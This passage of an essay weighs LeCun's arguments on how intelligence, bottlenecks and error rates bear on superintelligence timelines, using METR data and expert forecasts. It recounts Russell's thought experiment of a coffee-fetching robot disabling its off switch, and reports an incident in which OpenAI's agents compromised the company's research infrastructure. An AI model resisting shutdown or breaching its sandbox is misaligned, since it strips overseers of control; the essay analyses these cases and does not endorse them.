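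Choosing what to work on may be one such part. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

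The effect on the final product is still modest. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two cover different periods. Research done in October may not show up in a released model for months, so this comparison will be more informative in 2027.

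### Models of the bottleneck

Computing power may limit AI research even if agents master every skill, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Economists describe such limits with a formula that combines two inputs:

output = (½ × computeᵖ + ½ × labour ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here labour includes the work of AI agents, and p measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. When p is below zero, research needs both, and no amount of labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. The table shows how output changes when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

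| p | Labour × 10 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times the output | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.1 | 3.0 times | 1,024 times |

The three cases look much alike with ten times the labour, but with unlimited labour, one allows almost no acceleration and another allows an explosion. Past data cover only moderate changes, so they are a poor guide to what a vast supply of AI researchers would do.

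In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to estimate whether labour can replace compute in AI research. It could in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued the same year that estimates of this kind probably exaggerate the compute bottleneck, because better researchers would get more out of a fixed supply of compute. They would choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and waste less compute on bugs.

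In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky had guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. That would still be a revolution, despite the severe bottleneck. He added that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks. A small example comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the work, and one team stopped holding them.

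Experts still disagree about where AI research is heading. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research, followed by rapid acceleration, and others who regard AI as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use. The evidence since then favours the first group on how much of the work AI can do. Nobody yet knows whether AI research ability amplifies itself strongly enough for an intelligence explosion, and knowing how many dimensions intelligence has will not settle the question.

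### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepted much of what LeCun says about specialisation and still expected superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described what he called comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems in place of one machine that can do everything. Each system has a limited job, such as translating a text, designing a component or checking another system's work. The collection is comprehensive because one of its services is developing new services.

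In Drexler's picture, a collection of AI services could outperform people at every task even though no single system in it does. AI could also speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, since some services would write code, others would test it, and people could decide what to build next. Drexler thought this would be safer than a single agent with its own long-term goals, and closer to how engineers work. So an intelligence explosion remains possible even if every system has to specialise, as LeCun and his co-authors argue.

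The main criticism is that services would not stay separate. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that companies would turn tools into agents because an agent can act without waiting for a person, and that agents would learn faster because they can choose which data to collect. Richard Ngo and other early readers of Drexler's report doubted that separate services could keep up with one system that applies what it learns in one field to another. Chalmers briefly considered AI without goals of its own in 2010 and thought it might be a useful first step, but unstable in the long run because someone would eventually build autonomous AI.

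So far the critics have been more accurate about the systems, since companies sell general models that act as agents, and the same model writes software and designs proteins. Drexler has been more accurate about how people use them. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once, mostly on limited tasks, and people still set the priorities.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

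In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun also argued against fear of superintelligence on the ground that it is false to assume an intelligent system will want to take over. He thinks the drive to dominate others is wired into social species such as baboons, chimpanzees and people, while orangutans, which mostly live alone, lack it despite being almost as smart as people. An AI, in his view, will have such a drive only if someone builds it in.

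This argument would be just as strong if intelligence were a single number. Bostrom, who drew the line from mouse to Einstein, also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Someone who thinks that minds cannot be ranked at all may still fear a machine that is skilled at hacking and persuasion and wants power. Good also treated obedience as separate from intelligence. In the fuller quotation on Bookmate, he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

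LeCun's critics usually accept that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, but argue that a machine may seek control as a means to some other goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to him in a 2019 exchange on Facebook, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If success is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, its expected reward is 0.95. Disabling its off switch first would raise the expected reward to 1, so a robot that maximises its reward will do so if it can, even without an instinct for survival or power.

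LeCun replied that engineers would add a safeguard to the goal. For example, if the robot loses 10 points for disabling the switch, it would score −9 by disabling it and 0.95 by leaving it alone, so it will leave it alone. This works for any action that the engineers foresee and can describe. The dispute is therefore about whether they can foresee enough, which is harder with a more capable machine because it can find more ways to reach its goal.

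A recent incident partly supports both sides. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. It later restored the system with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes for incidents of this kind, and better ones might well have prevented this one. But OpenAI is a leading AI company, and its engineers had not foreseen what their agents would do.

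## What follows for when superintelligence might arrive

LeCun believes that superintelligence has no single arrival date, that it will arrive gradually, and that it is far off. Only the first claim follows almost directly from the idea that intelligence has many dimensions, because people who disagree about which abilities matter will also disagree about when machines have enough of them. To get from that idea to the other two claims, LeCun needs further premises about how fast machines improve at each ability and how much progress in one ability speeds up the others.

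### One timetable, several dates

Suppose machines far surpass the best humans in ten domains in these invented years, counted from some starting point.

| Domain | Year |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 |
| Programming | 2 |
| Persuasion | 4 |
| AI research | 5 |
| Biology | 6 |
| Medicine | 7 |
| Management | 9 |
| Driving | 11 |
| Plumbing | 16 |
| Childcare | 25 |

People who agree on every entry in the table could still give four different answers for when superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks one domain is enough would say year 1. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, came close to this view when he took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, as Imperatrice (2026) reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. Someone who worries mainly about AI that improves itself would choose year 5, when machines overtake AI researchers.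 Someone who requires machines to lead in most of the ten domains would say year 7, and someone who requires them to lead in all ten would say year 25.

The date for "most domains" also depends on which kinds of work count as separate domains. If wiring, roofing and bricklaying each counted as a domain alongside plumbing, and machines took the lead in all four in year 16, there would be 13 domains, and machines would not lead in most of them until year 9.

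In this timetable superintelligence arrives gradually, over 24 years. But suppose progress in the remaining domains becomes five times faster once machines overtake AI researchers in year 5. The 20 years between AI research and childcare then shrink to four, and machines lead in all ten domains by year 9. If progress became 50 times faster, they would lead in all ten within five months of overtaking AI researchers. In both cases, machines still master the domains in the same order.

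The number of domains doesn't show that superintelligence is far off either. If every date in the table were 40 years later, superintelligence would be distant but would arrive just as gradually.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which tests AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

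If progress doubled in speed from year 5, childcare would move from year 25 to year 15. That assumes the speed-up applies to childcare, which is among the least well-defined kinds of work. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so machines have not yet met the criterion of surpassing people at AI research.

### LeCun's dates

In December 2025 LeCun said that AI with something close to human or dog intelligence was five to ten years away at best, and quite possibly 20 years or more. That means 2030 to 2035 at best, and perhaps 2045 or later. He has often described an animal's understanding of the physical world as the hardest part of the problem, which may be why he gave one estimate for both dogs and people.

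His statements in 2026 fit this range. In February, at a summit in India, someone asked him whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* reports that LeCun, who was 65, answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him as saying in June that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", using a phrase that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had made popular.

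These dates depend on LeCun's beliefs that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI and that world models could, but only after much more research. In India, he argued that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions and that LLMs cannot do this, so he saw no alternative to world models (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). By June he had softened a little. Observer reports him saying that better language models could be one path, though "it's kind of a slow way".

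In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun explained why world models are taking so long. A language model can handle uncertainty by giving a probability to each token in a finite list, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, a model may be able to guess that a wall and a couch will appear, but not the texture of the carpet. LeCun said he and his colleagues at Meta had tried for about ten years to train systems by having them predict video, and he called one long line of this work a complete failure.

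LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Researchers take an image and a damaged copy of it, and a network turns each into a representation, a set of numbers that describes its content. A second network learns to predict the representation of the full image from that of the damaged copy. The representation can leave out details such as the carpet, so the second network doesn't have to predict them. However, the system may give every image the same representation, which makes prediction easy but useless. LeCun said that until five or six years earlier, researchers had only one good way to train such a system.

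This history is a reason to expect world models to take time, but not to expect every other route to take as long, and it has nothing to do with how many dimensions intelligence has. LeCun's dates are too late if further training lets LLMs do what he says they cannot, but even his figure of 20 years may be too short if world models prove as hard as video prediction was.

### Whether errors compound

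LeCun has also given a mathematical reason to doubt LLMs, mainly in talks from 2023 onwards. An LLM writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of a fatal error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
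| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With an error rate of 1% per token, an LLM would almost never write a page or two without a mistake. LeCun concluded that the method was doomed for long answers and that only a major redesign could fix it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and never corrected. Current models often correct errors. They check their reasoning before they answer, and agents that write software run the code and read the error messages. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of tokens but corrects 99 out of every 100 errors. Only 0.01% of tokens then contain a lasting error, and the chance of getting 1,000 tokens right rises from 0.004% to 90%.

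Some errors still go uncorrected, so longer tasks should be harder. But the formula sets no fixed limit on task length. If developers cut the rate of uncorrected errors to a tenth, a model can finish tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

The formula can be tested on real work. It predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By the formula, they should have completed about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46² = 0.21), but they completed 35%. In March, the formula would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks, and the agents completed 13%. This is only a rough test, because researchers may give the agents different kinds of work at different lengths.

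METR runs each task six times in its tests, and the results suggest why the formula fails. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only one task in 64, and fail all six times just as rarely. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it could not do, not from bad luck along the way. That is closer to LeCun's other argument, that LLMs lack particular abilities. Developers may be able to supply those abilities one at a time.

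### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR's main measure, the time horizon, shows how far LLMs have come despite their errors. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's chance of success on the curve is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do rather than the time the agent takes, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

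GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4 reached four minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which is 1,440 times as long as GPT-3.5's time horizon.

This was faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought that was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

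In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

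Time has a true zero and a fixed unit, but that doesn't make the time horizon a scale of ability, because equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the easier range.

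In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. On METR's original tasks, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubled. At that rate, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about five minutes.

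METR has too few short tasks to measure 99% reliability properly, but it expects the trend there to be similar. If so, going from five minutes to 16 hours would take 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about two and a half years, so on these assumptions requiring reliability delays the date but the trend still points upward.

Marcus's point about software matters more for LeCun's argument. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing data to estimate time horizons in fields other than software.

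| Field | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | about 20 months |

Computer use was far behind but improving at a similar rate, so METR put the lag at only about two years. Self-driving was improving more slowly. At its rate of one doubling every 20 months, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months at one doubling every four months. If such differences last, superintelligence will arrive gradually on any definition that includes driving. But METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which counts against the idea that the lagging fields are stuck. It had no data on jobs such as nursing and management.

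AI agents do much worse in ordinary work than their time horizons suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty requests, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's graph gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from the human timings, since METR's testers were new to each project and an expert might work up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also found that the length of task at which agents succeeded 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

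*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How LeCun's predictions have done

LeCun's least successful prediction was that a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no text explains this because it is too obvious, and that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun had underestimated how much physical knowledge a model can extract from text. He could reply that the models produce the right sentence without understanding tables, but his prediction was about what they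 could learn.

In March 2024 LeCun said that LLMs can't really reason and "certainly can't plan", and that they produce one word after another without planning the answer. This too now looks wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the internal workings of a Claude model as it wrote rhyming verse. The model often chose the rhyming word before it began the line, and when the researchers replaced that word internally, it wrote a different line to fit. Since then, agents have become able to carry out software projects that take people hours.

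LeCun has narrowed his claim in response. By February 2026 he had accepted that LLMs are strong where language supports reasoning, as in code, mathematics and law. In Seoul in October he again made an exception for mathematics and software. These exceptions are not arbitrary, though critics could complain that he makes one wherever LLMs succeed. In mathematics and software a computer can often check the answer, which makes it easy to train a model by trial and error. METR's November results show the same split between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement.

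LeCun has been more accurate about cars. No car has yet reached Level 5, the ability to drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a person could. Musk said that Tesla would reach Level 5 in 2021, but its new Cybercab is still at Level 4, able to drive itself only in certain areas and conditions. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) cited this record alongside LeCun's November reply to Musk. But LeCun overstated the point in February when he said that "we don't have" self-driving cars at all, since Waymo's driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers in several cities.

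LeCun's comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours shows that people need far less practice than machines do. It is weaker evidence about when machines will catch up, because a company can train one system and copy it into every car, while each teenager has to learn separately. A machine that learns a thousand times less efficiently than a person can still take over a job if somebody pays for the training.

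LeCun's claim about household robots also holds up. In 2024 he said that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher after seeing it once, and he made much the same point about robots in his reply to Musk. But he may be wrong about which technology will give robots this ability. When Fridman asked whether an LLM could build a model of the world good enough to drive or fill a dishwasher, LeCun said no, and he called the methods for adding vision to LLMs "basically hacks".

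Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 can now control physical robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. In demonstrations, it unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. According to Anthropic's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, it also did better than most AI systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic chose the demonstrations, and a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one in a cluttered kitchen. Still, LeCun did not expect this kind of progress from a model of this type.

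At a Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun repeated that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Nobody can test that claim until he specifies what an LLM would have to do to prove him wrong. His November reply to Musk was true and more specific, but it doesn't show how long machines will take to master driving and housework.

### Other people's dates

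Hassabis said in May 2026 that AGI was possible within the next five years, The Decoder reported. By AGI he usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. For more than a decade, Legg has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he repeated this in December 2025. He means what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Musk predicted in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity by 2030, according to Andhrajyothy.

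In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for their forecasts in the largest survey of the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

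| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected by | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | December 2025 | 2030 to 2035 at best, quite possibly 2045 or later | AI is close to human or dog intelligence |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | possibly 2031 | AI has all human cognitive abilities |
| Legg | December 2025 | 2028 (50% chance) | AI can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | March 2028 (a goal) | AI can do the work of an AI researcher |
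| Musk | January 2026 | 2030 | AI is smarter than all of humanity |
| Surveyed researchers | autumn 2023 | 2047 (50% chance) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply |
| Surveyed researchers | autumn 2023 | 2116 (50% chance) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and responded to the wording. Their views were also changing quickly. The estimate for every task moved from 2060 in a similar 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Both surveys took place before most of the progress described here.

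Forecasters on the optimistic side have made errors too. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, projected that by about now AI would finish software tasks that take people months, and that by the end of 2027 it would finish tasks that take them more than a year. Naam calculates that this overestimates task lengths in real research more than a hundredfold, though the group has since revised its forecasts. Most of these forecasters also have money at stake. OpenAI attracts investors by promising rapid progress with its current methods, while LeCun's company raised $1.03 billion on the premise that the industry has chosen the wrong methods.

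Many of these dates are compatible because they refer to different achievements. OpenAI could have its automated researcher in 2028, and machines could still be unable to do every human task in 2046. LeCun's and Hassabis's dates are also closer than their public arguments suggest, since LeCun's best case begins at the end of 2030 and Hassabis's five years run until May 2031. The two disagree more about how likely the early date is. Someone who expects an automated AI researcher to speed up work on driving, robots and everything else should think the early date more likely than LeCun does, even if he is right about how much LLMs still lack.
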